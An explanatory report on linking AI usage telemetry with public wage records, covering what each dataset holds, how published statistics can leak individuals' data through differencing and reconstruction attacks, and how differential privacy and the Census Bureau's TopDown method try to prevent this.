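# Linking AI usage records with public employment and wage data while protecting privacy

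## What would be linked, and what could it show?

Companies that develop AI systems keep detailed records of how people use them, and governments keep detailed records of who works where and for what pay. Linking the two could help officials and researchers see what AI is doing to jobs, wages and regions, but both sets of records describe real people, and careless linking could expose their private information. The developer's records, called usage telemetry, cover accounts, times, places, volumes of use, and labels that the developer assigns to conversations. The government's records are administrative data, which a public body collects to run a programme such as payroll tax, unemployment insurance or benefits. The most important administrative data for this subject are wage records, which are employers' regular reports to government of what they paid each worker.

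Linkage means joining two datasets, either record by record or through categories they share. Suppose a developer's telemetry for one quarter shows 200 accounts in Anchorage whose conversations are mostly about accountancy, and Alaska's wage records for the same quarter show 800 accountants working in the city, earning an average of $20,000 that quarter. "Accountants in Anchorage in that quarter" is a cell, meaning one entry in a table. An analyst can compare the two figures for that cell with those for other cities and later quarters, and check whether accountants' pay or numbers changed differently where AI use was heavier, without learning who any of the accountants are. In record-by-record linkage, the analyst finds each account holder in the wage records and follows that person's pay. Other joins fall between these two, such as linking by firm.

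### What developers record

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) shows roughly what a developer knows about a consumer. The company collects the user's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. It keeps the text of prompts, along with any files, images or audio. It also records the date and time of each request, the internet address, the device type and the product features used, and it infers a general location from the internet address. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* has a similar list for Claude. Neither list includes an occupation, an employer or a Social Security number, though a developer may be able to infer the user's job from a work email address or the conversation itself.

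Both policies exclude data that the companies process for business customers under separate contracts. This is a serious gap for a study of work, since many people use AI through an employer's subscription or inside software that another company has built on the developer's model. In the latter case, the developer may know which company pays for the service but nothing about the worker using it. Each developer also sees only its own products, so someone who uses three assistants appears in three separate logs. When someone uses one personal account for both work and home, the log mixes the two. Developers also define their categories differently. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) proposes that the Labor Department's planned AI Workforce Research Hub address this problem.

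Telemetry is logged as soon as a request arrives, so any delay comes from the developer's decisions about what to publish and when. The text of a conversation may not last, however, because OpenAI removes conversations within 30 days of a user deleting them, with exceptions for safety, legal duties and material it has already de-identified.

Conversations have to be sorted into categories before they are much use to a labour economist. The categories commonly come from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of jobs and their tasks, which has more than 900 occupation profiles. A language model reads each conversation and picks the O*NET task description closest to it. A request to find out why two ledgers don't match might be labelled as an accountant's task, and adding up such labels gives a rough measure of AI use for the occupation. But the label describes the conversation, not the user's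 occupation. The user may be a café owner doing the books or a student doing homework, so the 200 accounts in Anchorage could belong to far fewer than 200 accountants.

Beech (2026) notes in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* that the O*NET catalogue draws on an average of only 71 observations per occupation, is updated infrequently and contains some data from 2006. It is unlikely to include a task that AI has created or reshaped in the past year.

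### What governments record

American states collect wage records to run unemployment insurance. Federal law requires employers to report each employee's name, Social Security number and wages every quarter (Evermore and Raderman, 2026, *The case for enhanced wage records*). State agencies use the reports to assess employers' taxes and check the claims of people who lose their jobs.

These records cover far more jobs than any survey could. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses them to produce a quarterly count that covers more than 95 percent of US jobs, and the America First Policy Institute's *State Model Policy* puts the insurance system's share of civilian wage and salary employment at about 98.5 percent. The quarterly count leaves out the self-employed, certain farm and domestic workers, and railroad workers. These gaps make the records less useful for studying AI's effects, since a freelance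 translator who loses half of a year's clients to a chatbot doesn't appear in them before or after the loss.

Pelletier and Romich (2025) point out in *Supplementing state employment records with demographic data* that individual wage records lack age, sex and race, and that only eleven states report hours. The Census Bureau's Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics programme (LEHD) fills part of the gap. It uses Social Security numbers to follow workers between employers in the states' wage records, and adds demographic details from other government files. The programme covers over 95 percent of US employment, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *LEHD Data*. States choose whether to take part; 46 states and Puerto Rico did so in October 2022, according to Pelletier and Romich. Outside researchers can use the individual records only in secure federal centres, with an approved project.

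Estimates of the delay vary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *County Employment and Wages* (2026) published figures for the first quarter of 2026 on 28 August, about five months after the quarter ended. For LEHD, Beech gives a lag of four to six months, while Pelletier and Romich give about three quarters of a year for its main published indicators. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Workforce Indicators* (2025) announcement of 30 December 2025 highlighted hires from the third quarter of 2024, which had ended fifteen months earlier. National totals probably can't be published until the slowest states report. With any of these delays, a developer can release several new models before a quarter's wage data come out.

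Britain's payroll tax system collects data more often, because employers report to the tax authority every time they pay someone. The records cover almost every employee job since April 2014 and include gross earnings, tax, National Insurance and pension contributions, linked to a personal number and an employer's payroll scheme (Forth, Bryson and Palmou, 2025, *A Roadmap for Developing a New LEED Infrastructure for the UK*). An employer must report on everyone on its payroll if even one worker earns at or above a threshold, which was £123 a week in 2024–25. The data don't include occupation or workplace, and they give hours only in broad bands such as "30 hours or more". The statistics office uses them to produce monthly figures on jobs and pay, but the file it had deposited for outside researchers by mid-2025 stopped at December 2023.

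Nordic registers hold more information. Denmark's Integrated Database for Labor Market Research covers everyone in the labour force and every workplace, and Forth and colleagues describe how Statistics Denmark combines hourly earnings with its population and education registers and with firms' accounts. An analyst could use the database to compare recent graduates at two workplaces in the same industry, which the British file does not allow. But the database is annual, so it could easily miss a hiring freeze that starts in March and ends in October.

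### The missing occupation

Most US wage records do not state the worker's occupation, which is probably the most damaging omission for linking them to AI use. Conversations in AI usage records can be matched to tasks, and tasks to occupations, but wage records connect workers to employers and industries. The analyst therefore has to link the two by industry or place, and an industry mixes very different jobs. A hospital, for example, employs nurses, cleaners and billing clerks, so if AI removed a third of the billing work, the hospital's total headcount might barely change.

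The Anchorage example works because Alaska is unusual in collecting occupation codes. It began doing so in the 1980s to help train residents for better-paid work in oil and gas, according to Evermore and Raderman. About half of states collect extra fields such as occupation, hours or work location, but unevenly, according to the America First Policy Institute. Brookings' *States are innovating on labor market data. The feds could, too* describes only a small set of states as collecting occupation.

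Employers may fill in the field inaccurately. State officials told Evermore and Raderman about employers who enter one code for everybody, such as a hospital that lists its cleaners and nurses as doctors. Some states are considering asking for a job title instead, which software could then turn into a code.

If every state collected workers' occupations in its wage records, the Foundation for American Innovation argues, researchers could combine those records with occupation-level measures of AI use such as the Anthropic Economic Index, a published series on how people use Claude. For many detailed occupations, wage records would provide samples orders of magnitude larger than a monthly household survey can. Researchers would link the two sources by occupation, without having to match any user to a payslip.

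### What a link could and could not answer

Usage telemetry can show that people in one city ask AI for help with contracts twice as often as people in another, but not whether law firms in the first city hired fewer trainees. If those firms took on fewer staff, the drop would appear in wage records, which don't include whether any of the firms used AI.

Surveys may be a simpler way to close part of the gap. The Census Bureau already asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI, but the question is yes-or-no, and Beech points out that the bureau has not linked the answers to LEHD even though it holds both. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes adding three AI questions to the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of roughly 60,000 households behind the unemployment rate. That survey would then cover both AI use and employment, without needing a developer's logs. The proposal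 is good and inexpensive, but the foundation concedes that the sample is too small for a close look at subgroups within less common occupations.

That kind of detail matters because the effects so far look narrow, and a national average would hide them. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge the overall labour market effect to be small and somewhat mixed, with evidence of some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations.

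Entry-level hiring is therefore the most promising subject to study with linked data. LEHD shows when a worker first appears at an employer and how old the worker is, so an analyst could compare the hiring of young people where AI use is heavy and where it is light. Changes in pay are harder to study because a drop in quarterly earnings can mean a lower rate or fewer hours, and in most states' records an analyst cannot tell which. Analysts can also use LEHD to follow people who leave heavily exposed jobs through a period without work and into their next job. They cannot follow those who go freelance, because freelancers look the same in wage records as people who have stopped working.

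The linked data could also show regional gaps, provided the areas are large. An internet address gives the rough position of a device, which may be at home. A wage record gives the employer's address. Some states ask for the actual work location, but Evermore and Raderman found that some firms in those states list everyone at headquarters. A person who works from home for a company two counties away would count as a user in one place and an employee in another.

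Payroll files don't record fraud, ill health or emotional dependence on a chatbot, so studying harms beyond work would require other records. Wage records can be a base for wider linkage. A Washington State project joined them to driving licences, voter rolls, public assistance and birth records for 2010 to 2016. Similar linkage could help show whether people who lose work in exposed occupations turn to public assistance. But even with the four added sources, Pelletier and Romich could establish age and sex for only about 81 percent of workers. Adding health or police records would also pose much greater privacy risks than using wage files alone.

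Linked data alone would not show whether AI caused a change in employment. Interest rates, trade and demographic change all affect employment, and the Foundation for American Innovation adds that firms often adopt AI while they are expanding or restructuring anyway. In a linked table, a software company that cuts staff after a bad year and buys AI subscriptions in the same quarter will look like a company where AI replaced workers. To separate AI's effect from these other causes, researchers need to compare similar groups of workers or firms that differ in their access to AI, ideally for a reason unrelated to their prospects. Linked data can supply the dates and outcomes for that comparison, but researchers still have to identify suitable groups.

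Linking individual records can also mislead. A call-centre worker who loses their job after their employer installs a chatbot may never have opened an account with any AI developer. This worker would appear in data linked to consumer telemetry as a non-user who lost a job, and enough such cases would make AI use seem to protect against job loss.

### Whose secrets are at stake

Users have the most obvious interest in protection. AI usage records contain what people typed, which can mention an illness, a debt or a plan to resign, and wage records contain their identity, employer and pay. If the linked records leaked, a company could learn which employees had used AI against its rules, or a benefits agency could learn what a claimant had asked a chatbot.

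Protecting individuals' privacy does not automatically keep their employers' information confidential. Wage records reveal a firm's headcount, payroll, hires and departures, and telemetry could add what its staff are using AI to do. Even a cell as large as 5,000 warehouse workers in one county would reveal a single company's figures if they all worked there.

Developers want to keep commercial information from rivals. A breakdown of accounts by city, industry and quarter could show competitors where a developer is selling and gaining customers, even if each cell contained thousands of users at hundreds of employers and identified none of them.

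## How can statistics about groups expose individuals?

Readers who combine enough published totals and averages can sometimes trace them back to one person, even when the tables contain no names, because each figure is calculated from individual records. Statistical agencies use the term "disclosure avoidance" for methods that keep published figures from revealing facts about a person or firm. These methods must guard against both simple leaks, such as a table cell with one person in it, and elaborate attacks, such as a computer search through billions of published counts.

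### Small cells and subtraction

The 2010 US census published tables for every census block, the smallest area it uses, and one block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) combined three tables, one giving race, one sex and age band, and one ethnicity, to show that this resident was a White, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29. Statistics about a larger group can also expose individuals if everyone in the group shares the reported trait. If a table showed that all 40 accountants at a firm had asked a chatbot about finding a new job, their manager would know that each of them had done so.

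The usual remedy is a minimum group size, a rule that withholds any figure based on fewer than a set number of people. Suppose the minimum is 100. One table shows 101 AI users among the accountants in a city, with total pay of $2,020,000 for the quarter. Another shows 100 AI users among the city's accountants under age 65, with total pay of $1,985,000. Both tables meet the minimum, but subtracting the second from the first shows that the one AI user aged 65 or over earned $35,000. A colleague who knows an accountant of that age who uses AI can now work out that person's pay. Raising the minimum to 1,000 would not help, because someone could still subtract a table covering 1,000 people from one covering 1,001.

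If an agency withholds one town's figure because it covers only a few people, but publishes the county total and every other town's figure, anyone can recover the missing number by subtraction. This is called differencing. To prevent it, the agency has to withhold other figures as well, including some that would have been safe to publish by themselves.

People with inside knowledge can also use differencing. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork et al., 2026) repeats economist Nathan Goldschlag's example of a county with two breweries. If the government publishes the county's total brewery employment, each owner can subtract their own staff to learn how many people the other employs.

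Their own extension of the example needs no insider. Each of two towns, North Bend and South Bend, has one brewery and one bottling company, and the government publishes only totals that cover two firms. With invented staff numbers, the totals might be:

- 42 people in North Bend's two beer businesses
- 28 people in South Bend's two beer businesses
- 50 people at the two breweries
- 38 people at the two publicly owned firms, which are North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler

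Adding the last two totals gives 88, which counts North Bend's brewery twice and both South Bend firms once. Subtracting South Bend's total of 28 leaves 60, so North Bend's brewery employs 30 people. The other three firms must then employ 12, 20 and 8. An official who checked each total separately would find nothing wrong with any of them.

### Matching against outside data

None of these calculations produces a name. The attacker usually gets the name from another file that shares details such as age, sex and place. The U.S. Census Bureau's list of real cases includes one from 1997, when the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the medical records of a governor of Massachusetts. The hospital data had no names, but they could be matched to names on the voter roll because both files included birth dates, sex and postcodes.

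Workers are easy to match to records because many publish their job title, employer and city. A record of a 66-year-old accountant in Anchorage might fit only one entry in a list of licensed accountants. An employer could also identify particular staff from telemetry that has exact times but no names, because its network logs show when each office computer contacted an AI service.

### Too many accurate answers

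Even if an agency blocks every dangerous subtraction, it can safely publish only a limited number of accurate figures. *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) proved this for a database of *n* secret bits, one per person, where the bit might be 1 for an accountant who uses AI and 0 for one who doesn't. An analyst may choose any group of people and ask how many ones it contains, and the database's owner may add some error to each answer. If the errors are much smaller than the square root of *n*, which is 100 for 10,000 people, an attacker who asks enough questions can recover nearly the whole list with a practical amount of computing.

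Suppose the attacker guesses the whole list and gets 1,000 of the 10,000 people wrong, half in each direction. In a randomly chosen group, these errors mostly cancel, but the guessed total will still typically differ from the true one by about 16. If the owner's answers are accurate to within two or three, the attacker can reject the guess. After checking enough random groups, the attacker is left only with lists very close to the true one.

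A reconstruction attack works back from many published totals to the records behind them. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes a textbook's summary that "overly accurate answers to too many questions" destroy privacy. The attack needs at least on the order of one total per person, so an agency that publishes only a few totals can protect privacy with much less error.

### The 2010 census experiment

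The 2010 census produced more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people, or nearly 500 per person. Before making the tables, the Census Bureau exchanged some households' locations with those of other households, a method called swapping. It assumed that swapping and combining people's records into block totals would be enough to protect them.

Abowd and colleagues, a team of Bureau staff and contractors, tested that assumption with 34 of the published tables, which count people by sex, age, race and ethnicity. They treated each count as an equation. If a table shows three women aged 55 to 59 in a block, exactly three of the block's records must have those traits. They then used software that solves large sets of whole-number equations to search for individual records that fitted all 34 tables.

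Much of the work of inferring individuals' characteristics from group statistics requires only arithmetic. In *Escalation of Commitment*, Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024) work through one New York block by hand. It had 44 White women aged 22 to 24, of whom 43 were not Hispanic, so one was. Two women in that age group were Hispanic, and the block had no Hispanic Asian residents, so the second had to be the one woman in the "other" race category. They estimate that arithmetic like this can reconstruct everyone in 88 percent of occupied blocks, and suspect that the Census Bureau knew this in 2010 and judged the risk of identifying anyone to be very small. They may be right about the Bureau's reasoning, but an attack that anyone can do by hand is more worrying than one that needs special software.

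An attacker also needs to know whether a reconstruction is correct. To check this, Abowd and colleagues had the software look for the two most different sets of records that both fit the tables. In 70 percent of inhabited blocks, with 97 million residents, only one set fits when age is grouped into bands. An attacker can establish this from public data alone. For those blocks, the result refutes an earlier objection by Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, that a practically infinite number of different reconstructions fit the same tables.

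The attacker recovers only the swapped file with certainty, so the team also compared the reconstruction with people's original answers. Nationwide, 91.9 percent of the reconstructed records matched those answers on block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity. When the comparison used exact age instead, 46.6 percent matched, because the block tables group most adults into age bands.

The team then tried to attach names by matching the reconstructed records by block, sex and age to two other files. They counted a re-identification as confirmed if the name, race and ethnicity agreed with the census's own records. Marketing data bought around 2010 gave 68.5 million confirmed re-identifications. The other file simulated an attacker who already had everyone's correct name, address, sex and age. It gave 208.5 million.

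Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, argued that such numbers mean little without a comparison to guessing. They were responding to an earlier version of the experiment, which reported a 46.48 percent match on exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. In their simulation of 10,000 blocks, 52.6 percent of randomly drawn combinations of age and sex matched someone in the block. When they also assigned everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity, the expected match rate was 40.9 percent, not far below the Bureau's. Guessing did much worse in blocks with fewer than ten people, where random draws matched on age and sex only 2.6 percent of the time. The reconstruction matched on age, sex, race and ethnicity just over 20 percent of the time in those blocks.

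Abowd and colleagues reply that the simulation overcounts matches. If a block has one 30-year-old man, ten random guesses of "30-year-old man" would all count as hits, but their own method lets each real person match only once. Their more important reply is a comparison with two guessing methods of their own. One always picks the block's most common race and ethnicity, and the other picks at random in proportion to the block's population.

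| People and attacker's data | Inferences attempted | Reconstruction correct | Most common race correct | Proportional guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, marketing data | 166.1 million | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone, accurate data | 267.8 million | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| People unlike their neighbours, accurate data | 2.42 million | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

For the population as a whole, guessing does about as well as the reconstruction, and with marketing data the simplest guess does better. So the critics are right that 208.5 million is not a count of privacy breaches. The last row covers about 3.4 million people whose blocks have only one possible reconstruction. Each is the only person in their block of their sex and age band, and their race or ethnicity differs from the most common one there. Guessing mostly fails for this group, but the reconstruction is right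 about 19 times in 20 when it finds a match.

Muralidhar and Ruggles also argue that the confirmation step is circular. If ten White women in the same age group live in a block, the method assigns their ten names to ten identical records and then counts all ten as confirmed. They calculate that only 17.4 percent of Americans are unique in their block by sex and age group. This is another good reason to distrust the headline totals, but it doesn't affect the last row of the table, where each person is unique and there is only one name to attach. Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, also found that attacks using published census figures clearly beat guesses based only on the general population.

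The experiment therefore demonstrated a real leak that affected millions of people, rather than hundreds of millions. Ruggles and Van Riper also doubt that anyone would bother to exploit it, since race and age are not very sensitive and are often available from voter registrations. That is a fair point about the census, but it would be a weak defence for tables of pay and AI use, because most people would have much more reason to hide that information.

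### Differential privacy

Reconstruction attacks led computer scientists to look for a guarantee that would hold whatever else an attacker knew. Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, is a mathematical guarantee that a release changes little in probability whether or not any one person's data are included. A procedure *M* satisfies it if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

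for every pair of datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data, and for every set *S* of possible results. *M* is whatever turns the data into a published figure, including a step that adds random noise. *D* might contain a certain accountant's records and *D′* be the same data without them. *S* might be "the published count is above 100". Pr stands for probability, which here comes only from the noise, and *e* is the constant 2.718. Because *D* and *D′* can change places, the rule limits both increases and decreases.

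The remaining symbol, ε (epsilon), limits the privacy loss. At an epsilon of 0.1, including the accountant can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5 percent. At 1, it can multiply the probability by up to 2.7, and at 10 by up to 22,000, which is hardly a guarantee. These are upper limits, and the actual leak may be much smaller. If an employer knows everybody else's records and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the accountant is in the data, a release with an epsilon of 0.1 can raise that estimate to at most 52.5 percent, and one with an epsilon of 1 to at most 73 percent. Muralidhar and Ruggles quote Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, as saying that she thinks of epsilon as 0.01, 0.1 or, in some cases, about 0.7 or 1.1.

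The standard way to protect a count is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number drawn from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls away evenly on both sides. The width of the distribution depends on the sensitivity, meaning the most that one person can change the answer. One person can change a count of people by 1. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity divided by epsilon,

$$b=\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon},$$

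where Δ is the sensitivity, and the probability of noise of size *x* is proportional to $e^{-|x|/b}$. The average error, ignoring its direction, is exactly *b*. With a sensitivity of 1, moving the true count from 100 to 101 changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most $e^{1/b}$, which equals $e^{\varepsilon}$, as the definition requires.

For the 101 accountants, an epsilon of 1 gives an average error of 1, and the published figure falls within 3 of the truth 95 percent of the time. An epsilon of 0.1 gives an average error of 10, and the figure falls within 30 of the truth 95 percent of the time, so the table might show 94 or 112. An error of 10 would hardly matter in a count of 10,000, but it makes the subtraction unreliable. If the developer adds separate noise to both the 101 and the 100 at an epsilon of 0.1, the difference between the published figures will be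 off from the true difference of 1 by about 15 on average. Total pay needs more noise than a count because one highly paid person can change it by a large amount.

Privacy losses add up across releases, a rule called composition. The accountants under 65 appear in both counts, so their total epsilon is 0.2, because the two probability ratios multiply and $e^{0.1}$ times $e^{0.1}$ is $e^{0.2}$. A quarterly table with an epsilon of 0.5 would reach a total of 10 after five years for someone who appeared in every edition. Repeated releases are a real danger, since an attacker who sees the same count published 100 times with fresh noise can average most of the noise away. More refined calculations give a slower rise, closer to the square root of the number of releases, but allow a tiny probability that the limit fails. Losses do not add up across cells that share no people. If each person belongs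 to only one city, a developer can publish a count for every city at an epsilon of 0.1, and each person's loss is still 0.1.

Composition is hard to track in linked data because several organisations may publish figures about the same worker. If a developer and a statistical agency each use an epsilon of 1, the worker's total epsilon is 2, though neither organisation's documents would show that total. Exact figures from a third source have no finite epsilon.

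Differential privacy does not stop people from drawing true conclusions about a group. Abowd and colleagues give the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7 percent of residents identified as White alone in 2020. Anyone who guesses that a particular resident is White will probably be right, even if that resident never returned the census form. Similarly, if linked data showed that pay was falling for paralegals who use AI heavily, a lender could turn one down even if the study never included that person's records. Near, Darais and colleagues say in slides on their *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* that a private analysis should provide useful information about the population. People who object to the lender's decision need a rule about how lenders may use statistics, because more noise would protect them only by making the study useless.

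The Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census, but the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) has since barred it from adding noise to new statistical products.

### Why conversations are harder to protect

A census has one record per person, but an accountant may have 400 conversations with a chatbot in a quarter. If the developer publishes the number of conversations about accountancy, the sensitivity is at least 400, and at an epsilon of 1 the average error is at least 400 too. The developer can reduce the error by counting at most ten conversations per person, but that understates use by the heaviest users, whose work AI may be changing most. Counting users instead of conversations limits each person's effect on a single cell to one, but someone whose conversations fall under 30 different tasks still affects 30 cells, and the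 noise has to account for all of them.

If a developer protects each conversation separately, a small epsilon can make a person seem much better protected than they are. For an accountant with 400 conversations, an epsilon of 0.1 per conversation adds up to a total privacy-loss limit of 40. A minimum group size of 100 conversations can also fail to protect someone, because all 100 conversations about an unusual task may come from one person. Under either method, a person with three accounts can count as three people unless the developer knows that the accounts belong together.

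The text of a search or conversation can identify its author. In 2006, the internet company AOL released millions of search queries with users' names replaced by numbers. Two *New York Times* reporters traced one number to a woman in Georgia, partly through her searches about her town and people with her surname. Chatbot conversations are usually longer than searches and can include a CV or a complaint about a named manager. Software can delete names and phone numbers, but it may miss a description of the only patent lawyer in a small city and their current case.

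The Laplace mechanism adds noise to numbers, so a developer can't apply it to text. The developer can publish noisy counts of labels, provided that the labels don't contain private details. Task descriptions from O*NET can't reveal details from the conversations because they were written beforehand. But a language model that writes its own labels might produce "dividing the assets of a family trucking firm in Nome", which could expose the family even if the count beside it were pure noise.

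## What have the census and wage-record programmes learnt about protecting statistics?

The US Census Bureau has tried most of these protections on real statistics, including some made by linking two organisations' records. According to Dwork and colleagues, it has swapped census households since 1990 and added noise to wage-record statistics since 2002. It applied differential privacy to OnTheMap, a public map of commuting patterns, in 2008 and later to the 2020 census. The Department of Commerce's 2026 order now bars all of these methods from new products.

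### From swapping to the TopDown algorithm

Besides allowing the leak that the 2010 reconstruction exposed, swapping left outsiders unable to tell how far the published tables were from the truth. The Bureau kept the share of swapped households secret because the figure would have helped an attacker. Differential privacy works even if everyone knows the method. The Bureau decided in 2017 that its older methods would not protect the 2020 census against known attacks, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022). The Bureau later published the code for its differential privacy system, and trial versions of the 2010 tables that users could compare with the originals.

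*The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) describes the Bureau's method, which adds noise to each county's total directly. The simplest design would add noise to every census block and sum the blocks to get figures for larger areas, but the errors would accumulate. If each block's count were typically off by 3 people, the total for a county of 2,500 blocks would typically be off by about 150.

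The Bureau first used TopDown for the redistricting file, the tables from which states draw electoral districts. The file sorts residents into 2,016 categories, formed from eight kinds of living quarters, two age groups (adults and children), Hispanic or not, and 63 combinations of races. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. At each of six levels (nation, state, county, tract, block group and block), it takes counts from the confidential records, such as the number of Hispanic adults, and adds separate random noise to each.
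2. The noisy counts contradict one another, and some are negative. Starting with the nation, the software searches for a table of whole numbers, none below zero, that comes as close as possible to the noisy counts.
3. It repeats the search for the states, with the extra condition that they add up to the national table it has just fixed. It does the same for the counties within each state, and so on down to the blocks.
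4. It turns the block tables into a file of artificial person records, and the Bureau's ordinary software produces the published tables from that file.

The Bureau kept a few figures exact: each state's total population, the number of homes in each block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters in each block, such as prisons and student halls. State totals decide how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives, so even a small error could change a state's share. Castillo (2026) notes in *Former Biden official* that New York lost a seat after the 2020 count because it was 89 residents short.

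### The budget and the errors

An agency that uses differential privacy still has to choose epsilon. A Census Bureau presentation in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) describes the total epsilon as a policy decision for an executive committee. The trial tables of October 2019 used an epsilon of 6, and a later trial in April 2021 used 12.2. Many users found the trial data too inaccurate, and in June 2021 the committee chose 19.61 for the redistricting file, with 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing. Later tables from the same census had separate budgets.

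The epsilon of 17.14 limits what an attacker could learn from all six geographic levels together. As a single limit it guarantees almost nothing, because one person's record could change the probability of some result by a factor of about 28 million. Protection is stronger against someone who knows a person's neighbourhood and wants to find their exact block. Only the block counts can reveal that, and the Bureau gave single blocks just 4 percent of the privacy budget for people, compared with about 35 percent for states. Under the Bureau's accounting, epsilon shrinks roughly with the square root of the share, so the limit for this question is about 3. That gives real protection, though less than the values of around 1 or below that Dwork has in mind.

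The size of the noise doesn't depend on how many people live in a place, so percentage errors are larger in small places. Even if the Bureau had used a block's whole share of the privacy budget on a single count, the noise would typically have been about 3 people. An error of 3 is 10 percent of the population of a block with 30 residents, but 0.006 percent of a county with 50,000.

For areas with at least 500 people, the Bureau aimed to get the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population right to within 5 percentage points at least 95 percent of the time. In its tests on 2010 data, the final settings met this goal for block groups with 450 to 499 residents and for towns with 200 to 249. The Bureau set no such goal for single blocks. It warned that some would show children living without adults, or occupied homes with nobody in them, and advised users to combine blocks.

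The ban on negative numbers causes a different kind of error, which more data won't average away. Suppose one block in a group of 20 has 40 Native American residents, the other 19 have none, and the noise added to each count is typically 3. About half of those 19 blocks will get a positive count by chance. The software can't offset these with negative counts, but it must still make the blocks add up to about 40. On average, it will subtract three or four people from the count for the block where they live and add them to blocks with no Native American residents.

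### Objections from states and researchers

Kenny, Kuriwaki, McCartan and colleagues (2021) found a related bias in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting*. They drew simulated electoral districts from the April 2021 trial data and found that the algorithm systematically undercounted the population of racially or politically mixed precincts. Courts require a state's congressional districts to have nearly equal populations, and the researchers concluded that districts drawn from the noisy data would probably break this rule as courts now interpret it. They also found that analysts could still predict individuals' race accurately from the data. This is true but a weak objection, because differential privacy was never meant to prevent such inferences.

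*Census TopDown* (2022), which used reconstructed 2010 data for Texas, was more reassuring. It found that mapmakers could still draw districts with tolerable population balance, and that analysts could still detect racially polarised voting, which they need to show in many cases under the Voting Rights Act. The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because a difference of a few dozen people can matter for a congressional district but would be trivial for most state and local ones. Districts drawn from earlier censuses were also probably never exactly equal in population, because those counts contained errors too.

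Alabama sued in March 2021, arguing that federal law entitles states to actual counts rather than altered ones. That June, three federal judges refused to block the method, largely because the Bureau had not yet released the data and the state could not show harm from them. Alabama dropped the case in September, so the judges never decided whether the noise was lawful.

Demographers worried most about small areas and minority groups. In *How differential privacy will affect our understanding of health disparities in the United States*, Santos-Lozada, Howard and Verdery (2020) calculated death rates using populations from the 2019 trial data. The rates changed greatly for Black and Hispanic residents of small and rural counties. If a county records five deaths in a group of 1,000 people but the noisy table shows 800 people, the death rate appears a quarter higher than it is. However, the 2019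 trial used an epsilon of 4 for people, less than a quarter of the final figure, so its errors were much larger than those in the published census.

Defenders of the method reply that a census has large errors before anyone adds noise. From a follow-up survey, the Bureau estimated that the 2020 census missed a net 5.0 percent of Hispanic residents and 3.3 percent of Black residents, and counted 1.6 percent too many non-Hispanic White residents. A typical undercount in a city with 100,000 Hispanic residents would therefore be 5,000 people, and the privacy noise would be tiny by comparison.

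The best test of this reply comes from several of the researchers who had criticised the trial data. *Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods* (Kenny and colleagues, 2024) compared TopDown with swapping on 2010 data and found them about equally accurate. The errors from both were generally no greater than those from other sources, though sometimes substantial in places with few people. The raw noisy counts were too inaccurate to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial groups. The fitting step therefore introduces a bias but removes a lot of noise, which was probably worthwhile for most users. I would give the comparison with other errors less weight in the smallest places, where privacy noise adds to an undercount that nobody has measured.

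### The 2026 ban and the plans for 2030

A Department of Commerce order of 4 June 2026 requires the Census Bureau to prefer "coarsening", which means rounding figures, grouping categories or publishing ranges. The Bureau may withhold figures only as a last resort. Its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had raised concerns about the accuracy and trustworthiness of statistics, and it counts swapping and synthetic data as noise. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, describe the change as a move back towards the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau had called insufficient.

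The order reasonably aims for accuracy, but rounding also introduces error. Rounding to the nearest ten gives an average error of about 2.5, the same as Laplace noise with an epsilon of 0.4, but only the noise comes with a privacy guarantee. If a rounded table shows 110 accountants and a reader already knows of 104 of them, the reader can be certain that at least one more is in the data, because 104 would have been rounded down to 100.

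Coarsening also removes detail, and statistics on small communities have little to begin with. *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026), from APDU, an association of public data users, points out that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants. According to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, Bureau officials conceded at a conference in August that the order would prevent them from publishing some data they had released in the past. That month the Bureau indefinitely delayed the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in September that the delay was a direct result of the order.

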